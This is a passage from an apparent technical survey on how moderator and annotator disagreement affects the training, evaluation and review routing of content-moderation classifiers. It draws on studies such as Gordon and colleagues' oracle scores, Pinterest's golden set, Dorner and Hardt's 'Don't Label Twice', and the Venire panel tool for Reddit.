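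An annotator's past labels helped more than demographic information. When Sorensen and Choi gave the model only one past label per person, its error on sarcasm rose from 0.156 to 0.185. Removing demographic information made no difference on sarcasm and only a slight one on irony. The runners-up, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), did no training and instead gave GPT-4o ten of each annotator's past labels (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

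Ignatev and colleagues found that language models were good at reproducing individual annotators' rating habits. One annotator in the paraphrase dataset used the middle of the scale far more often than the others, and the models did the same when predicting that person's ratings. The models were worse at predicting disagreement on items that looked straightforward, and often predicted a unanimous answer when the annotators had been divided. The competition didn't test predictions for new annotators, because everyone in the test data had already appeared in the training data.

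### One label per case or several

A team with a fixed number of votes can label many cases once each or fewer cases several times. None of the studies above compared these approaches with the same number of votes, but a simple calculation suggests that single labels are better for training.

Suppose the classifier has to learn how often moderators remove a certain kind of comment. Let V be the variance in soft labels between comments of this kind, and W the average variance between votes on the same comment. With B votes in total and m votes per comment, the team can label B/m comments, and the average vote on each has a variance of V + W/m. The variance of the estimated removal rate is therefore

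(V + W/m) / (B/m) = (mV + W) / B

For a fixed number of votes, the standard error of the average soft label is smallest when each comment gets one vote (m = 1), because a second vote on the same comment adds less information than a first vote on a new one. For example, if the soft label is 0.8 for half the comments and 0.2 for the other half, the variance between comments (V) is 0.09 and the average variance of votes within a comment (W) is 0.16. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points if the team labels 1,000 comments once, and 2.5 points if it labels 200 comments five times.

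The calculation assumes that finding new comments takes no effort and that each vote comes from a randomly chosen moderator. Collecting several votes per comment makes more sense when comments are scarce, as in a small community or for a rare violation. It may also help when a dataset is so small that the classifier memorizes individual mistakes. Little is lost by collecting extra votes when new comments no longer improve the classifier. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, for instance, got similar results with 80% of their training data. A compromise is to request extra reviews only for uncertain items, as Facebook (2020) does with CLARA.

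One label per comment can't show how often moderators disagree, so a team should set aside some votes to measure this. With 10,000 votes, for example, it could label 8,500 comments once and collect five votes on each of 300 others chosen at random.

### What carries over to moderators

A moderation log has many cases that were labelled only once. Single labels can't be used to find and drop split cases or to calculate soft labels for individual comments, but a classifier trained on them can still learn roughly the same scores as it would from soft labels. If moderators would vote six to four to remove each of 1,000 similar comments, about 600 will be labelled "remove" in the log, and the score with the lowest loss for such comments is 0.6.

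The removal rate in a moderation log reliably estimates the share of moderators who would remove a comment only if each moderator was equally likely to handle it, which isn't the case when volunteers choose their own comments. Suppose Robin removes all sarcasm, while five colleagues keep it, and chooses to handle 60% of the sarcastic comments. The log will show a removal rate of 60% for sarcasm, although only one in six moderators would remove it. A classifier trained on this log with a threshold of 0.5 will therefore remove sarcastic comments. The team could prevent this by assigning part of the queue at random. It could also give each moderator's decisions equal total weight within each type of comment, provided that everyone has handled some of each type.

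Moderation logs can contain far more decisions per person than most crowd datasets, which helps when modelling individuals. The Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied average about 3,000 actions per human account. But if moderators handle different kinds of comments, the model has to predict how a moderator would treat spam from how that moderator treats sarcasm. Past decisions may also reflect rules that have since changed, and a new moderator has no past decisions.

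A model that reproduces each moderator's decisions also reproduces the inconsistency between them. If a platform used it to predict what the moderator on duty would decide and enforced that decision, two users who posted the same sarcastic comment could get opposite decisions depending on the time of day. The model would also copy habits that have no basis in the rules, much as the language models in the competition copied one annotator's tendency to choose the middle of the scale. A classifier trained on majority or soft labels would at least give identical comments the same score.

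A platform that predicts how each moderator would vote needs a fixed way to combine those votes into one decision, and someone has to choose whose votes count. The individual predictions may be more useful within the moderation team, for finding rules that moderators interpret differently.

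## Testing a classifier when the moderators disagree

A classifier's test score depends partly on how the test cases were labeled. Labeling mistakes make a good classifier look worse than it is, but majority labels can make it look better than it is, because a decision that matches the majority counts as correct even if some moderators disagree with it.

### Mistaken labels and divided votes

Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random. A perfect classifier will match only the other 90%, so it scores 90%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10), for a score of 86%. If a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, then

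measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The errors have also narrowed the gap between the two classifiers from five points to four. If 20% of the labels were wrong, the gap would be three points.

The damage is worse when violations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 comments are violations and 10% of the labels are wrong, 45 violations and 95 permitted comments are labeled "remove". A perfect classifier flags the 50 real violations. Its measured precision is 45/50, or 0.90, but its measured recall is only 45/140, or 0.32.

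This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. If the same moderators misread a slang word in both the training and the test cases, the classifier will learn their mistake and the test will count it as correct.

If, after careful reflection, six of ten moderators would remove a comment and four would keep it, any decision will go against at least four of them. On a test set of such comments, a classifier could score 100% against the majority labels even though 40% of moderators disagreed with each of its decisions.

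### The oracle classifier

To find out how much disagreement limits a classifier, Gordon and colleagues use an imaginary classifier, called an oracle, that always picks the decision most reviewers chose. It scores 100% against majority labels by definition, but lower when each reviewer's vote is counted separately. The table shows results for the oracle and the classifier from the first section on the eight comments used there.

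| Comment | Votes (remove–keep) | Votes matching the oracle | Votes matching the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9–1 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 6–4 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 4–6 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 2–8 | 8 | 2 |
| F | 1–9 | 9 | 9 |
| G | 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| H | 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 32–48 | 68 of 80 (85%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) |

No classifier could match more than 85% of these votes. The classifier's mistakes on C and E count equally against majority labels, but the mistake on E counts three times as much against individual votes, because it loses six votes and the mistake on C loses two.

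No classifier can beat the oracle's accuracy, but one can beat its score on some other measures. The oracle recovers 25 of the 32 votes to remove, a recall of 0.78, while a program that removed every comment would have a recall of 1. The oracle's AUROC is 0.84, partly because it outputs only "remove" or "keep". A classifier that ranked the comments by their soft labels would reach 0.93.

### Disagreement-adjusted scores

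Gordon and colleagues use the flip rates described earlier to remove the estimated slips from each comment's vote. They then draw ten labels per comment from the corrected vote and calculate the usual measures against those labels. They apply this method to a neural network based on a popular design from Jigsaw's toxicity competition.

| Classifier and test labels | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
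| Neural network, one label per comment | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Neural network, disagreement-adjusted | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle, disagreement-adjusted | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Oracle, uncorrected votes | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |

The network's AUROC falls from nearly perfect to 0.726. Removing the estimated slips raises the oracle's AUROC only from 0.697 to 0.734, so slips explain little of the gap between the oracle's score and a perfect one.

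Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's results as the best that any classifier could achieve. That can't be right for recall, since the network's recall is already slightly higher. It is also doubtful for AUROC, because a classifier with graded scores can beat one that outputs only yes or no. The network's precision is far below the oracle's, so it still had a lot of room to improve, even if 0.726 looks like its limit.

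The oracle's adjusted accuracy was 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles and 79.5% for rating adult content. On two traditional machine-learning tasks, it was 91.1% for labelling images and 99.7% for choosing the right meaning of a word. The researchers consider the corrections on the traditional tasks small, though the nine-point correction for images is not trivial, even if it is less than half the one for adult content. These comparisons are rough, because most of the datasets had no repeat labels and the researchers had to estimate slips with a less reliable method. On adult content, where they could use both methods, the less reliable one gave 83.5% instead of 79.5%.

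The researchers checked the adjustment on comments that the same person had rated at least three times. It brought the accuracy score 27% closer to the accuracy measured against people's most common answers, and AUROC 36% closer, so most of the error remained.

The researchers acknowledge that the annotators may not resemble the platform's users. Because each annotator counts equally, the easiest way to raise the score is to please the majority. Badly chosen settings can also inflate the score, so the researchers recommend that competitions fix them in advance. Scores from different datasets are comparable only if each is divided by its oracle's score.

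A team can calculate the oracle's score before it trains anything, and Gordon and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 cases are enough. But small panels inflate this score. If moderators are evenly divided on a comment, no decision can satisfy more than half of them, yet the majority on a three-person panel drawn from them will average 75% of the votes. The team can avoid this in a pilot study by using some moderators to find the majority decision and others to score it.

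### When a written rule decides

A disagreement-adjusted score estimates how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. That is the right measure if a platform wants to know whether readers find comments toxic, since readers can hardly be wrong about whether they feel insulted. It is harder to defend if the platform has a written rule that moderators may misapply. For example, a classifier that correctly kept the Instagram post about Arabic insults would have agreed with only two of the five moderators who reviewed it.

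In that situation, the classifier is not the cause of the low score. But if the rule does not settle the case, the share of moderators who agree is useful again. A team can report both how often the classifier agrees with moderators and how often whoever is responsible for the rule judges it to be right.

### Fairer ways to score a classifier

The simplest improvement is to report results separately for comments that reviewers agreed on and comments that divided them. Suppose a test set has 900 unanimous comments and 100 split ones. One classifier gets 96% of the unanimous comments and 60% of the split ones right, while another gets 93% and 87%. Both make 76 errors, so they have the same overall accuracy. But the first contradicts every reviewer on only 36 comments, while the second does so on 63. A platform will find these errors the hardest to defend.

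Classifiers score low on split comments partly because the label depends on which moderators happen to be on the panel. If moderators as a whole split 60–40 on a comment, the majority of a random panel of five will take the less common view 32% of the time, so a classifier that always chose the more common view would score only 68% on such comments.

A team can also compare the classifier with its moderators. It sets aside one moderator's decisions, so that they aren't counted as agreeing with themselves, and checks how often that moderator and the classifier each agree with the other moderators. It repeats this for every moderator and averages the results. In the table of eight comments, moderators agree with one another 77% of the time on average. The classifier agrees with them 72.5% of the time, so it is slightly worse than a typical moderator. The oracle reaches 85% just by predicting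 the most common decision, so a classifier can beat the average moderator without understanding the rule any better.

If a platform uses the classifier's probabilities, for example to set a threshold for automatic removal, it can compare them with soft labels. The classifier's scores for the eight comments differ from the soft labels by 14 percentage points on average. These comparisons need many votes per comment. If a classifier correctly gives a 60–40 comment a score of 0.6, that score will still differ from the soft label by an average of 23 points with three reviewers and 12 points with ten.

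### Pinterest's golden set

When a written policy determines the correct label, the usual solution is to test against labels from experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform tests both human reviewers and language models this way. Specialists trained in the policy label a "golden set" of items and settle any conflicts, so that each item has one answer. Policy experts, who write the rules, make the final decision on what the rules mean.

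Pinterest measures reviewers' reliability, or how well they agree with one another, and their correctness, or how well they match the golden set. It calculates reliability with Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for pairs of reviewers. If reviewers agree with each other but often contradict the golden set, they probably share a misunderstanding and need retraining. If they disagree with each other, either the policy is ambiguous or their training has failed, and Pinterest reviews both the policy and the training.

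The golden set also needs unusual cases, which a random sample would mostly miss. Pinterest's software sorts images into 256 broad visual groups and checks how many of those groups appear in the set. To choose new items, another model estimates how likely each candidate is to belong to the existing set, and the specialists concentrate on the least likely ones. A separate measure tracks how far the set's mix of content differs from what users normally see.

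Tian and colleagues used a golden set for adult content to compare several kinds of labellers. The table gives some of their results as percentage-point differences from those of a single non-expert reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that a labeller wrongly flags.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
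| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, prompt to limit false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the language models performed about as well as a single non-expert. With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 was roughly as accurate as the non-expert, but it caught more violations and wrongly flagged many more permitted items. False positives would matter more in practice, because most items on the platform are permitted, whereas the golden set is balanced between violations and permitted items. But ordinary permitted images are probably easier to classify than the edge cases in the set, and newer models may do much better.

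Pinterest now uses language models instead of panels of three reviewers to estimate how common violations are. According to Tian and colleagues, this cut costs by a factor of more than 30 and turnaround time by a factor of 10. A companion paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, puts the model's accuracy within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5%. Tian and colleagues report the same differences for GPT-4.1, but they also found that it flagged a share of the golden set 13.8 percentage points larger than a single reviewer did. Similar accuracy and F1 therefore don't guarantee a similar estimate of how common violations are. Pinterest could correct for this with the formula given earlier, but prefers to publish the simpler figure and monitor the model's error rates. The model must reach a minimum score on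 the golden set before launch, and people check a random sample of its labels afterwards.

When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the golden set under the new rules. Before anyone enforces the change, comparing the old and new labels shows which decisions it would reverse. Pinterest also reruns its tests regularly. A lower score on the newest items suggests that users are posting things the model can't handle. If the same model and prompt get a different score on an old version of the set, the likely cause is a technical fault.

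The framework fits a written policy well, but it hides disagreement among the specialists themselves. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the specialists disagreed before settling on an answer, and an item they disagreed on counts as much as one they all found obvious. Keeping the original votes would let Pinterest report separate scores for the two kinds of items.

### How many reviewers each test case needs

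A team with a limited number of reviews can test a classifier on many comments with one label each or on fewer comments with several each. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one label per comment is better for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, provided the total number of labels is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception.

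Suppose one classifier is 85% accurate and another 80%, and each label is right 80% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the expected gap between their scores from five points to three. A majority vote of three reviewers is right about 90% of the time, which widens the gap to four points. But with the same number of labels, the team can test on only a third as many comments, so the random error grows by a factor of 1.73 while the gap grows by only 1.32. The better classifier will score higher about 91% of the time if the team labels 600 comments once each, and about 84% of the time if it labels 200 comments three times each. These figures assume that the two classifiers make their errors independently.

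*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

This helps teams whose logs have one label per case, but the proof has conditions. Every label must be more likely right than wrong, which fails for sarcastic comments if Robin, the lone dissenter, labels most of them. Label errors also must not be more common on comments the better classifier gets right. Dorner and Hardt add that several labels per case may be worthwhile if new cases are expensive or if the team needs to know a classifier's exact accuracy. They also recommend collecting several labels for a small sample at the start to find problems in the instructions.

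*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the opposite way. It simulated tests based on five real datasets, including Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. In each simulation, one model answered like the human raters and the other gave partly random answers. The study tested which combinations of item count and raters per item could reliably tell the two apart. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, but this nearly always required more than ten raters per item.

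The two results differ mainly because they concern different measures. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that more items are generally better for testing whether a model matches the majority vote, while more raters are better for testing whether it captures the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer.

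The best number of raters per item also rises if a simulation accounts for the same people rating many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that it rose from 9 to 20 on toxicity data. One likely reason is that a strict rater is strict on every item, so a test needs more raters to average out individual habits.

These numbers may not apply to moderators. The distribution that Pandita and colleagues fitted to the toxicity data implies that two raters disagree about 36% of the time, compared with 14% to 23% in the Reddit audits. A volunteer team of six also can't supply ten reviewers.

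A team with only one label per comment can still test a classifier's probabilities if it chooses the right measure. The average squared error, like the training loss, is lowest when the score equals the share of moderators who would remove the comment. The average absolute error is lowest at a score of 1 even if only 60% would remove it, so it rewards overconfidence.

### When either decision is acceptable

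All of these tests assume that a vote to remove a comment is a vote against keeping it. But a moderator may consider both decisions reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a forced choice and distinguishes its effects from accidental errors and from real differences in how people understand the task. It proposes letting people select every answer they consider reasonable, and calls those answers a response set.

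Making moderators choose one label can overstate their disagreement. Suppose six of ten moderators vote to remove a comment, but three of the six would also accept keeping it, and two of the other four would also accept removing it. Removal is then acceptable to eight of the ten and keeping to seven, so the highest agreement a classifier can reach on this comment is 80% rather than 60%.

Guerdan and colleagues mainly study language models that replace human raters, for example in judging whether text is toxic. Developers usually choose such a model by checking how often its answers match those of people who had to pick just one. Suppose people who find both answers reasonable tend to pick "not toxic", while a model that also rates both as reasonable tends to pick "toxic". The model will appear to disagree with them even though it rates the same answers as reasonable. A worse model could score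 higher because it happens to pick "not toxic" in these cases.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. That is the worst case, but it shows that the rating form people fill in can affect which model a developer chooses.

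A moderation team could first ask each moderator for a decision, then ask whether the opposite decision would also be defensible. Asking in this order would stop moderators from answering "either" to avoid hard cases. It would also help the team separate comments that divide moderators from comments where nobody minds much which decision is made.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can contradict each other on as many as 20% of cases, if they never err on the same case. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how often such contradictions occur among copies of a toxicity classifier. They trained 40 copies, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the random choices during training, and kept the 35 whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from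 the original's.

At least two of the 35 copies contradicted each other on 34.2% of test posts. For a second classifier, trained on Jigsaw's data, the figure was 23.9% across 18 copies. Gomez and colleagues compare this to judges deciding cases by coin flip, and argue that it violates users' right to free expression.

The comparison overstates the problem because the chance that at least one copy disagrees rises with the number of copies, just as the share of disputed comments rises with the number of reviewers. Two randomly chosen copies disagreed on only 8.4% of posts for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second. On posts where the first classifier's copies conflicted, typically about 86% of them gave the same answer. Still, a platform that retrained such a classifier could expect about one decision in 12 to change, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

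The copies contradicted each other more often on posts that had divided human annotators, although they were trained only on majority labels. They also conflicted on some posts where the annotators were unanimous, so human disagreement can't be the only cause. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* found that decisions varied widely among nine classifiers trained on different datasets. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that even a single language model used to grade text often gave the same text different scores when run again.

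An accuracy score from a single training run or a single set of answers can't show this kind of inconsistency. To measure it, a team can train a classifier several times, or run a language model several times on the same comments, and count how many decisions change.

A team that wants to replace its classifier can also save work by having moderators review only the comments on which the old and new versions disagree. Comments on which the versions agree can't affect which is more accurate. If the versions disagree on 8% of 10,000 comments, 800 reviews are enough to compare them on all 10,000, and moderators will see which decisions the switch would change.

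## Predicting disagreement to decide which cases need more reviewers

Sending every comment to a panel would more than double a moderation team's work, even if a third person votes only to break ties. Most of the extra reviews would confirm the original decision. A team could get much of the benefit with fewer reviews by using panels only for the comments that need them. To do that, it has to predict how other moderators would vote before asking them.

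### Two ways to predict a split

The direct way to predict disagreement is to train a model on how much reviewers' labels vary for each case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, using photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist. The model learned to predict which new images doctors would disagree on, so that those patients could get a second opinion. This approach needs several labels per case, but not the names of the people who gave them.

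A tempting shortcut is to train an ordinary classifier and treat scores near 0.5 as a sign of disagreement. Raghu and colleagues prove that this overestimates disagreement if people see information that the model doesn't. Suppose "Nice one, genius" appears equally often in friendly banter, where every moderator keeps it, and in arguments, where every moderator removes it. A classifier that sees only the comment will score it at 0.5, as if the team were evenly split, although moderators who can see the thread never disagree about it. If q is the share of moderators who would remove the comment in a given thread, then

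disagreement implied by the score = actual average disagreement + 2 × variance of q

Here q is 0 in half the threads and 1 in the other half, so its variance is 0.25. The score implies that two moderators would disagree half the time, but they would in fact always agree.

In practice, the direct method has a smaller advantage. On the retina images, it predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the best version of the shortcut. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found no real difference on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. Their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual variance of the ratings, whether it predicted the variance directly or calculated it from a predicted distribution. These crowd annotators probably saw little that the model didn't, which would remove the direct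 method's advantage.

Zhang and Çöltekin's models also predicted whether annotators would disagree at all, with an F1 of 0.92 on the toxicity data. A program that always predicted disagreement would also score 0.92, because annotators disagreed on about 85% of these comments. The models tended to underestimate the sharpest disagreements, in which annotators split into two opposed camps.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that a model can rank comments correctly by disagreement but underestimate how much there is. A correct ranking is enough to decide which comments should go to a panel first, but to plan how many reviewers it needs, a team must also know how much disagreement to expect.

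Most moderation logs can't support the direct method because they contain only one decision per case, but they usually record who made it. Venire, the review tool that Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit, uses this record to predict each moderator's decision separately. The researchers put a marker for a moderator in front of a comment and train BERT to predict what that moderator decided. For a new comment, the model makes a prediction for every member of the team. If it predicts that one moderator would remove a sarcastic comment and the other five would keep it, the predicted removal share is one in six, and the chance that two randomly chosen moderators would disagree is 0.33.

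### Venire's test on toxicity ratings

Koshy and colleagues first tested their model on Kumar and colleagues' crowd ratings, counting "moderately toxic" or worse as a vote to remove. The five raters split three to two on about 30% of the comments. Without the raters' identities, the model predicted which comments these were with 70% accuracy, roughly what it would have scored by never predicting a split. Its AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that its predictions were somewhat informative. The AUROC rose to 0.74 when the model was given the identities of the five people who had rated each comment.

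The researchers then simulated a moderation queue. For each comment, they drew one of the five ratings at random as the first moderator's decision. They ranked the comments by priority and sent the top ones to a panel, where a second rater voted and a third broke any tie. They measured consistency as how often the final decision matched the majority of all five raters, and counted the reviews used and the disagreements the panels revealed.

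Koshy and colleagues compared several ways of prioritizing comments for additional review. One was random, and another put the comments with the highest predicted disagreement first. The most successful method ranked comments by the gap between the first moderator's decision and the predicted share of moderators who would remove the comment. For example, if the first moderator kept a comment that the model predicted 90% of moderators would remove, the gap was 0.9 and the comment went near the top.

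With this method, sending just over 30% of comments to panels gave results about as consistent as sending all of them. A team with 1,000 comments a week would need about 300 to 600 extra reviews instead of 1,000 to 2,000, depending on how many panels needed a tiebreaker.

The simulation somewhat overstates how accurate panels are, because it drew the panel's votes from the same five ratings that defined the correct answer. If those five were split four to one, any three of them would produce the right majority. A panel of three drawn from a larger group divided 80–20 would produce the wrong majority 10% of the time.

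### Why the most divided comments gain least

Sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement to panels revealed more disagreements than choosing comments at random, but it barely improved consistency. Koshy and colleagues note that this contradicts the suggestion from Raghu and colleagues' work that such cases benefit most from a second opinion.

A panel can't find the majority view if the team doesn't have one. If a team is split 50–50 on a comment, a panel's decision is effectively a coin flip, just like a single moderator's. If the team is split 90–10, a panel will usually correct a first moderator who belongs to the 10%. The table compares 100 comments of each kind, assuming a large team whose members vote independently.

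| Division of the team | Who reviews | Extra reviews | Chance that two identical comments get opposite decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | One moderator | 0 | 50% |
| 50–50 | Panel for every comment | 150 | 50% |
| 90–10 | One moderator | 0 | 18% |
| 90–10 | Panel for every comment | 118 | 5% |
| 90–10 | Panel only if the first decision is the less common one | 19 | 4% |

Panels on the evenly divided comments use the most reviews and achieve nothing by this measure. The approach in the last row does slightly better than universal panels, with less than a sixth of the extra work. On average, ten of the 100 comments get the less common decision at first, and panels reverse about eight of those decisions. The other 90 comments never go to a panel, so a panel can't overturn their decisions by chance.

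This calculation assumes that the model always predicts the more common decision correctly. If it did, the team could skip the panel and follow the model. Panels are useful because they reduce the errors caused by wrong predictions. Suppose 90% of moderators would keep a comment, but the model predicts that most would remove it. If the first moderator keeps it, the team will convene an unnecessary panel, but the two additional moderators will both vote to remove it only 1% of the time.

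The model's errors matter more on divided comments. If the team is split 50–50 but the model predicts a large majority for removal, every first decision to keep a comment goes to a panel, and panels reverse a quarter of these decisions. First decisions to remove don't go to a panel, so the removal rate rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though human reviewers make every decision.

The method also makes the majority's view harder to challenge. Panels would keep reviewing and overruling Robin's removals of sarcastic comments, even if the written rule forbids such sarcasm.

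Comments that split moderators evenly may still deserve a panel if the team does more than count the votes. In medicine, doctors who disagree can discuss the image and agree on a grade. Moderators can discuss the rule and add a sentence to it, which would settle future comments too. Koshy and colleagues couldn't simulate this benefit, but it was part of the reason they kept an alert in Venire for comments that divide moderators.

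### The test on a rule against rudeness

The toxicity data was unusually favourable for Venire because it was large, had five labels per comment, and used a standard, "toxic", that is vaguer than most moderation rules. Koshy and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which 34 crowd annotators applied r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", to comments from the subreddit.

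The annotators received a condensed version of the moderators' guidelines, which allow attacks on public figures and on arguments but forbid "excessive passive-aggression", such as claiming that another user can't read properly. They completed three practice questions with explanations. For each comment, they could see the post and any comment it replied to. To imitate a moderation log, the researchers collected only one label for each of 3,280 training comments. They collected ten labels for each of 200 test comments.

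The model predicted individual annotators' decisions with 73% accuracy and majority decisions with 77% accuracy. Using its predictions to assign comments to panels again improved consistency more than random assignment did, but about 60% of comments had to go to panels to match universal review. At 1,000 comments a week, that would be 600 to 1,200 extra reviews, twice as many as in the first test. Koshy and colleagues suspect that single labels made the task harder, but the training set was also much smaller and the rule was different, so they can't say how much each factor mattered.

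The annotators also tried to predict disagreement. They guessed whether at least five of six other people would agree on a comment, and earned 10 cents for each correct guess. Both the annotators and the model were right 62% of the time.

Matching humans at this task was a modest achievement. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comparisons involved a divided group, so always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. The model had some ability to find divided comments, since about 51% of those it flagged were divided, compared with 39% overall. People's guesses were no better than the model's, so a team probably can't rely on moderators to notice which of their decisions colleagues would dispute.

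### How moderators responded to Venire

Both tests used crowd annotators. The evidence from moderators comes from interviews. Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight moderators before building the tool and six afterwards, including five of the original eight.

Six of the eight wanted consistent decisions, but most weighed consistency against other goals, especially keeping workload and stress down. Five worried that panels would create more work, though four thought the load would be manageable if disagreements were rare. Three were concerned about delay, and one pointed out that after three days "the post is gone". Another suggested letting the first decision take effect immediately and using the panel as an appeal.

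Four thought the system might go unused. Two of them doubted that moderators would have the self-awareness to send their own decisions for review, and one proposed letting the model require a panel instead of suggesting it. Four also thought new moderators could act with more confidence if they knew a panel would catch their mistakes, an advantage the researchers hadn't expected.

In the finished tool, a comment sent to a panel stays in the queue until enough moderators have voted, and moderators can't see each other's votes before casting their own. Venire recommends a panel if it predicts that no side will reach a 70% majority, or that at least 80% of moderators will disagree with the decision someone has just entered.

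In the second interviews, moderators acted as newcomers to r/ChangeMyView and reviewed real reported comments for about 20 minutes. All six started panels when they were unsure. One did so over a comment that called another user a Marxist, which some people would take as an insult and others as a description. Another used a panel to guard against bias after noticing their own reluctance to remove comments from people on the other side of an argument.

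Five moderators considered a panel when the model contradicted their own decision, while only two did so when it predicted that moderators would disagree. This is close to the most efficient strategy in the simulations. Four also used the model's agreement as a reason not to start a panel. That saves work, but if the whole team makes the same mistake, the model will have learned it too, and nobody will ask for a second opinion.

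Three moderators said the predictions didn't influence whether they wanted to remove a comment, but Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice such an influence. This influence would be especially harmful in a panel, because votes that all follow the model's prediction add no information.

The model in this version learned from 3,369 decisions in r/ChangeMyView's log. It reached 75% accuracy on the 200 test comments, but Koshy and colleagues didn't test whether it could predict disagreement among the subreddit's moderators. They note that moderators choose which comments to handle, so a good score on held-back log entries wouldn't show how well the model predicts a moderator's decisions on comments they usually avoid. The moderators would have to label some comments outside their normal queue to test this.

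### Predictions with a guaranteed margin

A prediction of disagreement is easier to use if it comes with a margin of error. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained one model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators disagree about it. They used comments from Civil Comments with at least ten annotators each, 315,685 of them for training. They measured disagreement as

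d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

where a is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic. A unanimous vote gives 0, a nine-to-one vote 0.2, a six-to-four vote 0.8 and an even split 1. Learning both tasks together raised F1 for toxicity slightly, from 71.6% to between 71.9% and 72.5%.

The researchers calculated the margins using conformal prediction. In the simplest version of this method, the model predicts disagreement for a set of calibration comments that it wasn't trained on. The margin that contains 90% of its errors on those comments then becomes the margin around every new prediction. These intervals should contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average. The method works with any model, because a less accurate model gets wider intervals.

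Here the intervals were mostly 0.6 to 0.8 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. An interval from 0.20 to 0.84, for example, covers votes ranging from a 90–10 split to a 58–42 split. It would contain the true value nine times out of ten but would barely help a moderation team decide whether to call a panel.

The guarantee also applies only if new comments resemble the calibration comments, so it can fail when a new topic or new slang appears. The comments that Villate-Castillo and colleagues selected differ from the full dataset, with 39% toxic by majority vote compared with 8%. Even when new comments do resemble the calibration comments, the guarantee is an average over all comments. If a tenth of comments are sarcastic, the intervals could contain the true value for 95% of the other comments and only 45% of the sarcastic ones, and still reach 90% overall. The "true value" is how a group of crowd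 annotators voted, so the guarantee doesn't cover what a community's moderators would decide or what its rule means.

One of the methods produced narrower intervals, about 0.52 wide with the combined model, but they contained the true value only 79% of the time.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues propose sending a comment to a moderator when conformal prediction can't rule out either "toxic" or "not toxic" at the chosen level of confidence. Depending on the method, the classifier had contradicted the majority label on 35% to 42% of the comments flagged for this reason, so most of these reviews would confirm its decision. The researchers also propose sending a comment for review when the top of the disagreement interval exceeds a threshold that the moderator sets. For two of the three ways of training the combined model, catching 85% of the ambiguous comments meant also flagging 56% to 65% of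 the rest.

When every interval has the same width, the conformal step doesn't help the team choose comments for review. The top of the interval is the prediction plus a fixed margin, so the team would get the same list by lowering its threshold on the prediction. The margin is more useful as a warning about how imprecise the predictions are.

### Disagreement and the risk of a costly mistake

Platforms often send a comment to a person when the classifier isn't confident. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tests whether low confidence identifies the comments people disagree about. Yadav ran a commercial model, called System One in the paper, on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. The model answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and costs about $25 per million comments.

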